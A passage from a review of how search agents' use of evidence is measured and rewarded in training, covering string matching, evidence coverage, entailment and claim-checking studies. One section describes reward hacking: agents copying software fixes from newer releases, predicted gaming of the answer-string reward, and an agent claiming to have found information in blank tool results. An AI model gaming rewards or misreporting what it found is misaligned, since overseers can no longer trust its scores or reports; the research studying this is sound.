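The retrieved statements did almost as well as the expected rule. If only exact matches were useful, they should have done little better than random statements. A second retriever, which also found the expected rule 7% of the time, reached 0.571.

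#### How firm the result is

The difference between 0.580 and 0.604 is very uncertain. The 85 cases come from only 15 tasks, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.233 to +0.207. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein had set 0.05 as the largest loss they would accept, but they can't rule out a larger one. The advantage over random statements is better established, at 0.265 with an interval from 0.056 to 0.440.

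The result also depends on the classifier's training. For some lightly trained versions and for the most heavily trained one, using the retrieved statement lowered the score by about 0.15. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the expected rule scored 0.467, and the two retrievers' statements scored 0.450 and 0.526.

#### Useful but mostly not applicable

When the statements did not match, the retriever had mostly found rules that did not apply, rather than rules that said the same thing in different words. An annotator read the 79 such statements and judged 59 inapplicable, 10 partly relevant and 10 sufficient for the decision.

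It is unclear why the inapplicable statements helped. They were much closer in meaning to the customer's case than random statements, so they may have reinforced the relevant context. They were also about twice as long, which could account for some of the effect. Or they may have hinted at the correct decisions, because the pool includes statements about particular bookings and the benchmark derives its correct decisions from the same set of statements.

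For grounding, this makes the low exact-match figure less wrong than it looks. When a classifier decides correctly after reading a rule that doesn't apply, the decision is useful, but the rule does not support it. If only the 6 exact matches and the 10 sufficient statements count as support, 16 of the 85 cases (19%) had it. Exact matching found 6 of those 16, an $s$ of 38%. This estimate is rough because there was only one annotator, who knew the correct decisions, and the 10 sufficient statements come from just two tasks.

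#### Differences between kinds of case

The retriever's exact-match score depended heavily on which decision was correct. The expected rule was among the top five statements in 50% of the cases where the right decision was to refuse, 5% where it was to verify and none where it was to allow. The researchers suggest that the scores differ because prohibitions have more distinctive wording. A test with a larger share of cases where refusal is correct would give the same retriever a higher score.

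Across four retrievers, the expected rule was in the top five for 18 to 24% of the airline cases and 55 to 60% of the shop cases. Much of this gap probably comes from the size of the pool, which was 122 statements for the airline and 51 for the shop. When the researchers built the queries in the same way for both domains and measured the rule's rank relative to pool size, they found no detectable difference. The rule typically came about a tenth of the way down the list in both, which is about 12th place for the airline and 5th for the shop.

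### What "out-of-distribution" usually means

Tests on unfamiliar questions could show how the error rates change, but many tests described this way use more short-answer questions. *PiCA* (2026) trains a search agent on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and treats five other benchmarks as out-of-domain: TriviaQA, PopQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. *HindSearch* (2026) uses the same split. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) trains on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and includes Natural Questions among its out-of-distribution sets.

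These tests do reveal something about the agent. *PiCA*'s larger agent scored 46.0% by exact match on Natural Questions but only 19.7% on MuSiQue, probably in large part because MuSiQue's questions need more steps. But the gold answers are mostly names, dates and other short phrases, so $s$ and $f$ are likely to change much less than they would for totals or recommendations. Good scores on all five sets therefore don't show whether the metric still works when the type of answer changes.

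## What happens when agents are trained on the check?

Developers also use the check during training, so its errors both distort the agent's score and influence how it learns to search.

Many search agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each training question several times, a program gives every run a number called a reward, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the better runs. A common method, GRPO, compares each run with the other runs on the same question. If run $i$ earns the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

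$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

A positive advantage makes the words the agent wrote in that run more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

The reward usually depends on the final answer. On a hard question every run may be wrong, so the rewards and advantages are all 0 and the agent learns nothing, even if one run found most of the evidence. Designers therefore add some credit for retrieval when the answer is wrong, and the answer-string check is the easiest way to decide which runs get it.

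This credit is usually a small fraction of the reward for a correct answer, but its size hardly matters when every answer is wrong. Suppose five runs all fail, and one earns 0.2 because the gold answer appeared in its search results. Its advantage is 1.79, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.45. If that run had answered correctly and earned 1, the advantages would have been the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. Training would reinforce an accidental match as strongly as a correct answer.

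### The check as a bonus

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, use a version of this bonus. After each search, their agent writes a short summary of what it found, which they call self-evidence. If the format is valid, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} F_1 + 0.1 & \text{if the answer shares words with the gold answer and the agent searched} \\ 0.2 & \text{if it shares none, but the summaries contain the gold answer} \\ 0 & \text{if neither contains it.} \end{cases}$$

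Here $F_1$ measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the gold answer. *Search and Refine During Think* (2025) had already used a similar bonus of 0.1, also based on the agent's notes on its search results.

Searching the agent's notes instead of the tool output avoids counting a stray mention on a page unless the agent copies it. But the agent can write down a name it remembers, or list several candidates in case one is right. Zhong and colleagues don't report either behaviour.

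The bonus made little difference overall. A 3B model averaged 37.3% exact match over seven benchmarks with the bonus and 36.5% without it. The gain was 1.7 points on single-hop questions, which need one fact, and 0.2 points on multi-hop questions. An agent that wrote no summaries scored 36.9%. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation in training.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tested a reward closer to the check itself. A correctly formatted run with a wrong final answer earned an extra 0.1 if the gold answer appeared in the retrieved passages. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with GRPO and with PPO, an older method that uses a second model to estimate the reward expected from a given point in a run. The table gives average exact match on seven benchmarks.

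| Model and training method | Without the retrieval bonus | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| 3B, GRPO | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| 7B, PPO | 43.4% | 41.9% |
| 7B, GRPO | 42.0% | 41.0% |

The bonus lowered the score in three of the four cases, and larger bonuses lowered it further. Jin and colleagues suggest that agents already learn to search well from the reward for correct answers, because finding the right information makes a correct answer more likely. They add that the string bonus may constrain the search too much and interfere with what the agent would otherwise learn.

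Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either. It also uses only one kind of retrieval reward, so the poor result could be due to string matching, to how the bonus is added in training, or to retrieval rewards in general. The paper's conclusion that retrieval rewards have limited benefit is broader than its evidence.

### Comparing the string with the evidence

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, separate these possibilities by giving agents the same questions and varying both the retrieval signal and how it enters the training. They built each question from a set of smaller questions, $V$, and recorded the Wikipedia passages that support each one. This lets them compute three signals after the agent's $t$-th search:

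- **Answer match** is the answer-string check, applied to everything the agent has retrieved so far.
- **Evidence coverage** is the share of the smaller questions for which the agent has retrieved all the required passages.
- **Coverage with dependencies** counts a smaller question only if the agent also has the evidence for the earlier questions it depends on.

If $c_v(t)$ is 1 when the agent has the passages for question $v$, and 0 otherwise, evidence coverage is

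$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} c_v(t).$$

The third measure counts a covered question only if all its prerequisites also count, starting from questions with no prerequisites. If $S_t$ is the set of questions that count, the score is $|S_t|/|V|$. With all three signals, a search earns credit only if it raises the run's best score so far, so finding the same evidence again earns no further credit.

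#### A Burmese dynasty

In one example, the agent must name the dynasty of the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174. It needs three facts: the monarch was Naratheinkha, his father was Narathu, and Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty. The agent's first search returned passages about Naratheinkha, Narathu and another king, Saw Lu. These cover the first and third facts, but the results don't include the annotated passage that links Naratheinkha to his father.

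Evidence coverage is therefore 2/3. Coverage with dependencies is only 1/3, because Narathu's dynasty doesn't count until the agent has evidence that he was the father. Huang and colleagues don't give the value of answer match, but it should be 1, since the passage about Narathu names the Pagan dynasty. Saw Lu was a Pagan king, so his passage may well contain the string too.

Suppose the agent's next search finds the missing passage. The three signals would pay for it very differently:

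| Signal | Score after the first search | Credit for then finding the father |
|---|---|---|
| Answer match | 1 | 0 |
| Evidence coverage | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Answer match has already paid in full, so it gives the agent no reason to look for the link that would justify its answer.

Such gaps seem to be common. The gold answer appeared in the search results of 54% of the 3,840 runs saved from early training, while coverage with dependencies averaged 21%. A run that finds all the annotated evidence has a coverage of 1, so at most 21% of runs can have found it all. At least 32% must therefore have matched the string without the full annotated evidence. Some of these runs may have found the missing facts in other passages, which coverage doesn't count.

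In one such case, an agent had to name the university of a historian, Robert Rosenstone. It answered correctly after finding a passage that identified him and named Caltech, but its coverage was only 50% because it hadn't retrieved a second annotated passage about his career.

#### Results on seven benchmarks

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 14,000 questions, most of which needed two to four steps. Training used five runs per question, and each search returned three passages of about 100 words. They then tested the agents on 3,197 questions from four multi-hop and three single-hop benchmarks.

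They added the retrieval credit in two ways. The first is a bonus for the whole run:

$$R_i = F_1 + 0.25 \times \text{(final retrieval score)}.$$

If the bonus puts a run above average, training reinforces everything the agent wrote in it, including useless queries and a wrong final answer. The second way, local credit, does not change the reward for the answer. It compares the results of each search with those of the search at the same position in the other runs, and applies the resulting credit only to the words of that query. A productive query can then get credit even in a run that ends with a wrong answer.

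The table gives the average F1 for the final answers.

| Training | Multi-hop | Single-hop | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 46.26 | 56.65 | 51.25 |
| Answer match, whole run | 48.38 | 57.28 | 52.66 |
| Evidence coverage, whole run | 48.40 | 57.22 | 52.64 |
| Coverage with dependencies, whole run | 48.05 | 57.99 | 52.82 |
| Answer match, local | 49.33 | 58.03 | 53.51 |
| Evidence coverage, local | 51.07 | 57.88 | 54.34 |
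| Coverage with dependencies, local | 49.37 | 56.84 | 52.96 |

The string check was a fairly good reward here. With local credit, it produced about 73% of the gain that evidence coverage did, without annotated passages. The two differed by only 0.15 points on single-hop questions, which means little, but the string check was 1.74 points behind on multi-hop questions, as one would expect if it ignores missing links such as Narathu's son. The exact differences should be read with some caution, because the paper gives one figure per method without a margin of error, and the researchers used these benchmarks while developing the method.

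#### Why the assignment of credit matters

When Huang and colleagues gave a bonus for the whole run, the choice of signal hardly mattered, with all three scoring within 0.2 points of each other. Coverage had an advantage over answer match only when credit went to the search that earned it. Of the two coverage measures, the one that requires the dependencies scored very slightly higher with a whole-run bonus but 1.4 points lower with local credit, perhaps because it delays credit for useful evidence until a later search.

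Local credit can also penalize a useful search that the string check merely fails to reward. In the Burma example, the search that finds the father earns 0 from answer match. If another run happens to find the string "Pagan dynasty" on its second search, the search that finds the father falls below average and gets negative credit.

To test whether the credit has to reach the right search, the researchers shuffled it among runs on the same question. The score for training with evidence coverage then fell to 52.22, still above training on answers alone, while the score for training with answer match fell to 50.39, below training on answers alone. Sending credit to the wrong query therefore did more harm when the credit was based on answer match than on evidence coverage.

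Another test by Huang and colleagues may help explain why Jin and colleagues saw so little benefit. Jin and colleagues rewarded retrieval only when the answer was wrong, whereas Huang and colleagues rewarded it in all runs. When Huang and colleagues restricted local answer-match credit to questions on which all five runs had the same answer score, F1 was 51.32, almost the same as with no retrieval credit. When they gave credit only on questions where the answer scores differed, F1 was 52.07. So most of the benefit did not come from the questions that every run got wrong, which were the original reason for the bonus. The comparison is imperfect because both restrictions also reduce the total credit, and the two studies use different models and answer rewards.

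#### Finding evidence and using it

The better scores seem to come mainly from better searching. On 1,200 separate questions, local coverage credit raised average coverage from 27.5% to 32.0% with about the same number of searches. The number of questions with none of their annotated evidence covered fell from 616 to 551, and the number with all of it covered rose from 142 to 167, which is still only 14% of the questions.

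At the same level of coverage, the agent trained with this credit did not consistently answer better than the agent trained only on answers. Training had apparently not taught it to make better use of what it found, but the comparison isn't exact because the two agents reached each level on different questions. The comparison also doesn't test whether the answers depend on the evidence, which would take interventions like those used for Search-G1. The researchers made this comparison only for coverage, so it's unknown whether answer match also improved the evidence or mostly produced more matching strings.

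Results from Han and colleagues also favour coverage. They point out that a single document can satisfy a reward for finding the answer. When they retrained Jin and colleagues' method on a small computing budget, the 1.5B agent searched 0.45 times per question and averaged 11.9% exact match. Their own agent, rewarded for evidence coverage, searched 3.1 times and scored 22.6%.

Much of that gap arose because their agent also learned from four example runs by a stronger model. When they gave competing methods the same examples, the best reached 20.4%, compared with 22.0% for a version of their agent trained on HotpotQA. Removing parts of that version gives a cleaner comparison. With the examples but only an answer reward, it scored 16.5%, and adding the coverage reward raised this to 20.0%.

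### Do agents exploit the reward?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes agents that had to repair software but instead copied the fix from a newer release of the same package. Search agents could do something similar with the answer-string check. In the Hawaii example, a query naming both main American parties would almost certainly return the word "Republican", whether or not the agent had identified the governor. An agent could also learn to prefer long lists, which contain many possible answers.

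This is a prediction, since none of the studies above shows an agent learning such tricks. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, answers improved along with the string reward, perhaps partly because the agents saw only three short passages per query. An agent that can open whole web pages would have many more chances to match the string by accident.

The closest demonstration involves a different reward. *Proof-of-Use* describes "tool-call hacking", in which an agent earns rewards for correct answers and valid tool calls while its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. The paper offers two kinds of evidence from DeepResearcher, an agent trained with those rewards:

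- After retraining with a larger set of tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that reads pages in depth.
- When the researchers replaced a tool's results with the single word "content", the agent wrote that it had found the information and carried on.

The first finding is weak evidence of hacking, because an agent may use one tool heavily and still read its results. The second is much more direct evidence, since there was nothing to find, but the paper includes only one shortened example and calls the pattern consistent without giving a rate. Neither finding involves a reward for retrieving the gold answer.

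#### Rewarding the use of evidence

The remedy in *Proof-of-Use* requires the agent to state after each tool call whether the results were helpful and, if so, to cite the relevant passages by number. It averages three rewards:

1. A citation reward of 1 if the statement is well formed, consistent and cites passages that exist, and −1 otherwise.
2. A sensitivity reward. If the agent called the results helpful, the program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of "yes" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the agent said "no", the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise.
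3. An answer reward. Early in training, this mostly reflects how well the cited passages support the answer, according to a model judge. As the agent improves, it shifts towards whether the answer is correct.

Unlike the answer-string check, the second reward depends on how the agent uses the text. But it tests the agent's statement about the evidence, not its final answer, so an agent could learn to recognise irrelevant passages and still answer from memory. The third reward makes this less likely, though it places less weight on support as training proceeds.

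The resulting agent scored 4 to 11 points higher than the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven short-answer benchmarks, according to a model judge. Adding an irrelevant tool also lowered its score less on a set of biomedical questions, from 45.6 to 43.9, compared with a drop from 38.9 to 31.8 for the original DeepResearcher. Given blank results, the new agent reported that it had found nothing relevant and would try another tool.

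These scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from better grounding. The new agent was first fine-tuned on examples written by GPT-5, which could account for part of its lead, although fine-tuning alone produced a much weaker agent. The main results measure whether answers are correct, not how often they change when the evidence changes. Removing the reward for support made training unstable, so the reward at least helped the agent learn.

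### Questions without a short answer

None of these studies trains an agent with the string check on open-ended questions. Huang and colleagues built their training questions to have exactly one answer each, and all the benchmarks in the comparisons above have short answers or were scored against short answers.

Jin and colleagues did train agents to write long answers, but without the retrieval bonus. They rewarded word overlap with a reference answer. The agents were trained on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and also tested on ELI5, where people ask for simple explanations. The 7B agent trained with GRPO scored 50.4 on ASQA, against 43.7 for a model trained on the same questions without search. On the unfamiliar ELI5 questions, it scored 27.5 and the model without search scored 28.0. Agents with search scored slightly lower on ELI5 for every model size and training method they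 tried. Word overlap is a poor measure of an explanation, so these results don't prove that searching was useless, but they give no sign that the benefit carried over from ASQA.

The bakery example suggests that training on the string check could discourage an agent from collecting the records it needs. Suppose five runs all give the wrong total. In one, the agent retrieved all five daily records but added them incorrectly. In another, it retrieved only Monday's record, which includes the address 73 Mill Road. If no other run matches, the check rewards only the Monday-only run, which gets an advantage of 1.79, while the run with all five records gets −0.45.

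When a question asks for a recommendation, the check can't supply a reward unless the benchmark stores a target product. If it does, the check would encourage searches that return long product lists. The support reward in *Proof-of-Use* could in principle work for such questions, because a model judge can compare a recommendation with its cited evidence without a gold answer. The agent would then learn to satisfy the judge, even where the judge is mistaken.

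## Can matching by meaning replace matching by string?

Methods that match by meaning don't depend on the exact wording of the gold answer, and most start from the agent's answer. They measure how similar that answer is to the evidence, test whether the evidence entails it, or split it into small claims and check whether the evidence supports each one.

The same example can go through all of them. Suppose someone asks who was Roman emperor when the volcano destroyed Pompeii, and the agent's tool output contains two passages:

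- **Passage A:** "Vesuvius buried Pompeii in the autumn of A.D. 79."
- **Passage B:** "Titus was emperor of Rome from June A.D. 79 to 81."

The agent replies, "Vesuvius buried Pompeii in A.D. 97. Titus was emperor at the time." The emperor is right but the year is wrong. The gold answer is "Titus", so the answer-string check returns 1.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content should have similar lists. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, used embeddings to estimate how well a team of three agents grounded its answers. Their score for a run is the share of answer sentences that closely resemble some piece of evidence:

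$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{number of answer sentences with } m(s) \geq 0.65}{\text{number of answer sentences}}, \qquad m(s) = \max_{e}\, \cos(\mathbf{v}_s, \mathbf{v}_e)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_s$ is the embedding of an answer sentence $s$, $\mathbf{v}_e$ is the embedding of an evidence chunk $e$, and $m(s)$ is the cosine similarity between $s$ and its best-matching chunk. The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A sentence counts as supported if $m(s)$ is at least 0.65.

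A simple version uses word counts as the embedding. (Li and colleagues also start from word counts but then compress them, so their scores would differ.) If no word repeats within a text, the cosine is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two lengths. The agent's first sentence has six words and shares five with passage A, which has nine:

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{6 \times 9}} = 0.68$$

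The sentence passes despite the wrong year. With the right year it would score 0.82, so the mistake lowers its score by only 0.14. The second sentence shares three words with passage B and scores $3/\sqrt{6 \times 11} = 0.37$, so it fails although it is correct.

Modern embedding models would probably do better on the second sentence, because they can relate different wordings. They still have trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could tell texts apart by their numerical details. Their average accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Accuracy was at chance level for four-digit integers, the form of most modern years.

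Like the string check, the score favours agents that read more. Because it takes the best match over all chunks, extra text can raise a sentence's score but never lower it.

Li and colleagues compared their score with a model judge on ten runs and found a correlation of 0.43. With so few runs, the 95% interval, from about −0.27 to 0.83, is too wide to show whether the two measures agree. On the 26 hardest tasks the average support was 0.000, although 14 of those runs ended with a usable answer. The tasks come from GAIA, whose answers are often a word or a number, so there may have been too little text to compare. Li and colleagues use the score for lightweight triage and acknowledge that it can miss entailment and numerical errors.

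### Entailment

An entailment model takes some evidence and a claim, and estimates whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. It should classify the agent's first sentence as contradicted, because passage A gives a different year. The second sentence is harder because only the two passages together show that Titus was emperor at the time. Passage A doesn't mention him and passage B doesn't mention Pompeii, so a model given one passage at a time should classify the sentence as left open both times.

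*Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) compared entailment and embedding similarity on three multi-hop datasets. It scored how well each method separates the needed passages from distracting ones, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Entailment never scored above 0.67 when passages were judged one at a time, even when the model was given the gold answer. Embedding similarity scored 0.76 to 0.89. When the entailment model was given both needed passages at once, its score rose from 0.664 to 0.881, and on single-fact questions it scored 0.951.

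The smaller entailment models can read only a few pages, so they can't always be given all the evidence at once. The paper instead splits the question into sub-questions and checks each passage against the one it should answer, so passage A only has to establish when Vesuvius buried Pompeii. On passages needed for a later step, this raised the score from 0.546 to 0.840. The score held up fairly well for questions with four steps, at 0.804, but the method depends on having the right sub-questions.

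#### Choosing a threshold

An entailment model returns a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold at which an answer counts as supported. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested how well such a threshold carries over between datasets. Sinha's detector combined embedding similarity, entailment and word-level similarity into a score that is higher for less supported answers. For each dataset, Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of the unsupported answers and counted how many supported answers the detector also flagged.

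| Dataset | Source of the unsupported answers | Supported answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Several language models | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |

The detector was perfect on swapped answers but useless on HaluEval, where the errors were subtle changes to plausible answers. Its threshold was 0.474 for Natural Questions and 0.060 for HaluEval. Unsupported answers in HaluEval scored 0.332 on average, so the detector would have missed most of them at the Natural Questions threshold.

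The entailment model on its own also flagged every supported HaluEval answer. That model was old, and a stronger combination of entailment models lowered the rate to 57%. GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model used as a judge, wrongly flagged only 7%, but it caught 67% of the unsupported answers instead of 95%. Sinha estimates that embeddings would still flag about 78% of supported answers at that lower catch rate, so the difference in catch rates does not fully explain the judge's advantage. The result is evidence against these particular detectors on subtle errors more than against entailment in general. In the test by Joren and colleagues, an entailment model was slightly better than string matching.

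### String matching and entailment on the same recommendations

Recommendations have no single correct wording, which makes them a good test for these methods. *TRACE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that recommend restaurants, hotels and attractions and quote customer reviews as evidence. Its data are 10,000 synthetic conversations based on real Yelp reviews.

The researchers' string test checks whether each quotation in a recommendation appears in the cited review. It uses a fuzzy match that requires 80% similarity by default. The researchers also tried 70%, 90% and an exact match on seven systems that don't use a language model. The threshold made no difference, and every system scored 99.7% or 99.8% at all four settings, because these systems paste review text into templates. The researchers didn't repeat this test on systems that use a language model, where paraphrased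 quotations could make the threshold matter.

They then used an entailment model to test whether the reviews support each sentence of the recommendation. The table shows six of the systems.

| System | Quotations found in the reviews | Sentences the reviews entail |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 99.8% | 19.3% |
| Embedding search | 99.7% | 16.8% |
| Most popular places | 99.8% | 15.3% |
| Itinerary planner | 99.7% | 11.0% |
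| Language model without extra retrieval | 98.2% | 3.8% |
| Language model that must quote a review | 99.2% | 3.3% |

#### Where the rankings changed

Fuzzy matching scores the first four systems within 0.1 points of each other, so it can't really rank them. Entailment separates them, and the system that recommends the most popular places falls from a tie for first to fifth among the seven template systems.

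The language-model system that must quote a review has more of its quotations matched than the other language-model system in the table, but the reviews entail slightly fewer of its sentences. Zhao and colleagues also report a combined score that accounts for how much a system quotes and whether it cites reviews near its claims. The system that must quote came first of five language-model systems when this score used fuzzy matching, and third when it used entailment. With entailment, keyword search also overtook embedding search overall, but only by 0.149 to 0.146.

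The combined score is needed because a system can avoid wrong quotations by not quoting at all. One system wrote almost no quotations and scored 99.8% on fuzzy matching, but its combined score was only 0.008.

#### Why entailment was so low

Five annotators checked the quotations from three of the systems. By majority vote, they found 97% of the quotations from the system that must quote to be supported, compared with 77% for the language model without extra retrieval. Yet the system with the better quotations scored slightly lower on entailment. Both results can be right, because the annotators judged the quotations, while the entailment model scored whole sentences, including claims the system added around the quotations.

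In a sample of recommendations from the keyword system, about a third of the sentences could never pass the entailment check because they were either introductions such as "I'd suggest this place" or ratings and prices that don't come from reviews. Even if all of those scored zero, the remaining sentences would average only about $0.193/0.673 = 29\%$, and most of them contain text copied from a review. The entailment model therefore probably rejected many well-supported sentences.

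Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on formal text left the entailment model poorly suited to informal reviews, and they caution that nobody has validated it on this kind of writing. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 changed the scores by at most 0.005 on a small sample, because the model's confidence was nearly always very high. Stable scores can still be wrong, so developers need to compare an entailment model's output with human judgments on their own kind of text.

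### Splitting an answer into claims

A claim checker first splits the answer into small statements and then tests each one, often with an entailment model. The Pompeii answer might become:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Vesuvius buried Pompeii. | Supported by passage A |
| This happened in A.D. 97. | Contradicted by passage A |
| Titus was emperor when Pompeii was buried. | Supported by A and B together |

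The answer scores 2 out of 3, and the reader can see which part is wrong. This is much more useful than a similarity score of 0.68.

The result depends on how the program splits the text into claims. If it rewrites "at the time" as "in A.D. 97", the third claim becomes "Titus was emperor in A.D. 97". Passage B contradicts that, so one mistake now counts twice. If the program doesn't split enough, a mistake can go uncounted. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker tends to accept a compound statement when the evidence supports only part of it.

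Bad splits seem uncommon with current models. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers about veterinary medicine, reports problems in 11 of 120 split passages that were reviewed (9%). Correcting the splits changed the scores by an average of 0.006 across all 120. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports one factual error in 410 claims, plus 13 claims (3.2%) that a reader couldn't understand without the surrounding text. Both samples come from ordinary explanatory text, and an answer that compares several options may be harder to split.

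Even splitting a claim well may not help. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved results when each small claim came with its own matching evidence and the checker judged the small claims reliably. When the evidence was coarse or the verdicts were unreliable, splitting could make no difference or make results worse. An agent's tool output is coarse evidence because it doesn't indicate which passage belongs to which claim.

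#### When the evidence is silent

A checker can also wrongly treat missing evidence as evidence against a claim. *HALLMARK* (2026) measured this error in software that verifies whether cited papers exist. Flagging every paper missing from any of three databases wrongly flagged 73% of the real papers. Flagging only papers missing from all three reduced this to 5%, but missed more citations with wrong details.

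The same applies to passages. Passage A does not mention Titus, but that omission doesn't count against the third claim. A checker should label a claim unsupported only after checking it against all the tool output, and should report contradictions separately.

### How well do checkers handle sums?

The standard test for claim checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims paired with source documents. High scores on it don't show that a checker can handle calculated answers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o mini explain its verdicts on about 30,000 of these claims and then classified the explanations. Most relied on finding a passage that states the claim or something close to it. Step-by-step checking was rare, at about 0.9% even in the dataset where it was most common.

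This probably overstates how easy the collection is, because the researchers dropped the 21% of claims on which the model disagreed with the official label, and those may well include the harder ones. But *GauntletScore* (2026), a checker that matches the best published results on LLM-AggreFact, also suggests that the collection is easy. Its two extra rules, one of which compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source, together decided only 189 of 29,320 claims. Comparing numbers would catch the wrong year in the Pompeii answer, but on its own it would also reject the bakery's total of 73, which appears in none of the records.

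In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, the document gives the boiling point of water as 212°F and the claim gives it as 100°C. MiniCheck-7B, a specialised checker, rejected the claim. A much smaller model that wrote out its reasoning accepted it, but first stated that 100°C equals 100°F. On claims that required arithmetic, both models did little better than guessing.

Their small model also made different mistakes in different fields. On general text, shared words misled it most often. On scientific claims, 41% of its errors came from requiring explicit evidence for every detail, and on mathematical claims, 43% were calculation errors. A checker that is too lenient on news can therefore be too strict on science, and a single overall accuracy score does not show this.

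Large current models can do such sums easily, so part of the problem is using small, cheap checkers. But the amount of evidence is a problem for any model. *Evergreen* (2026) considers claims such as "all reviews are positive", which can require reading over 1,000 records. The researchers found it infeasible to have people label such claims in full, so they used a program with hand-written queries as the reference.

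Another approach is to have the agent record its calculations. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calculates with code and attaches each numerical claim to the variable that holds the result. For the bakery, the claim "it gave 73 loaves" would link to a sum, and the sum to the five daily records. An evaluation that split answers into claims could recover support for 87.6% of this agent's claims, compared with 78.5% for the next best agent, which ran on GPT-5.4. Part of this lead may come from the system exposing more of its evidence to the evaluation. The link also proves only where a number came from. If an agent attached the claim "it gave 73 cakes" to the same variable, someone would still have to notice that the records count loaves.

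### Counting the facts an answer needs

Unlike claim checkers, which start from the answer, a nugget test starts from the question. Someone lists the facts that a complete answer requires, called nuggets, and a model checks which of them appear in the answer or in the retrieved text. Applied to retrieved text, the test measures how much of the required evidence was retrieved, without requiring particular wording.

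Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AuthTrace*, apply the idea to 2,099 questions about the works of five modern Chinese prose writers. An author's essays often return to the same themes in the same style, so many passages look relevant but don't support the answer. Each question comes with a set of quoted evidence, $E^*$. If $\hat{E}$ is the set of passages a system retrieves, the two scores are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{items in } E^* \text{ that } \hat{E} \text{ covers}}{|E^*|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{passages in } \hat{E} \text{ that support an item in } E^*}{|\hat{E}|}.$$

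In the Pompeii example, an agent that retrieved passages A and B and the winemaking article would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%. A model judges whether passages match, so a different passage with the same fact can count. The model's decisions matched people's 91.2% of the time for recall and 88.4% of the time for precision. The precision figure may be less impressive than it seems, because most retrieved passages support nothing, so on a typical sample a judge that rejected every passage would often match people's decisions too.

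| System | Evidence recall | Evidence precision | Answer score, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2, a newer version of the graph-based system | 88.3% | 2.1% | 69.1 |
| LLM-Wiki, which arranges the texts by theme | 88.7% | 15.7% | 67.5 |
| Simple retrieval | 74.1% | 12.7% | 59.9 |
| EverMemOS, a memory system | 76.4% | 5.2% | 53.3 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 65.4% | 20.2% | 52.8 |

Recall correlated strongly with the answer score (0.96), while precision did not (−0.39). Pooling easy and hard questions inflates the recall correlation, because questions that need more documents lower both recall and answer quality. But an experiment with simple retrieval supports the same conclusion. Increasing the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 15 raised recall from 67.2% to 76.7% and the answer score from 54.8 to 61.4, even though precision fell from 20.8% to 9.9%.

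Irrelevant text makes some models' answers worse. On questions that need at least three documents, HippoRAG2 and LLM-Wiki had almost the same recall, but when GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers, LLM-Wiki scored 68.1 and HippoRAG2 scored 56.7 because LLM-Wiki's evidence was more focused. Finding all the evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. The main model scored 69.8 on such questions when it was given exactly the quoted evidence.

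#### Agents that write their own queries

Agents search repeatedly, so it is important to know whether this link still holds when they do. *Beyond Relevance* combined 15 retrieval set-ups with four systems that write reports from news articles. For each system, it compared the share of nuggets found in the top 20 search results with the share found in the final report.

| How the system searches | Correlation |
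|---|---|
| One query | 0.83 |
| Three queries | 0.59 |
| Ten queries | 0.46 |
| Repeated searches to fill gaps | 0.16 |

With 15 set-ups, the last figure is compatible with anything from a weak negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one. The study also measured the retrieval results for the original request, whereas the iterative system wrote its own follow-up queries and read different pages. The low correlation therefore shows that testing the retriever alone is a poor guide to how an agent will perform. A grounding test should measure the nuggets in the agent's actual tool output, which may still predict its answers well.

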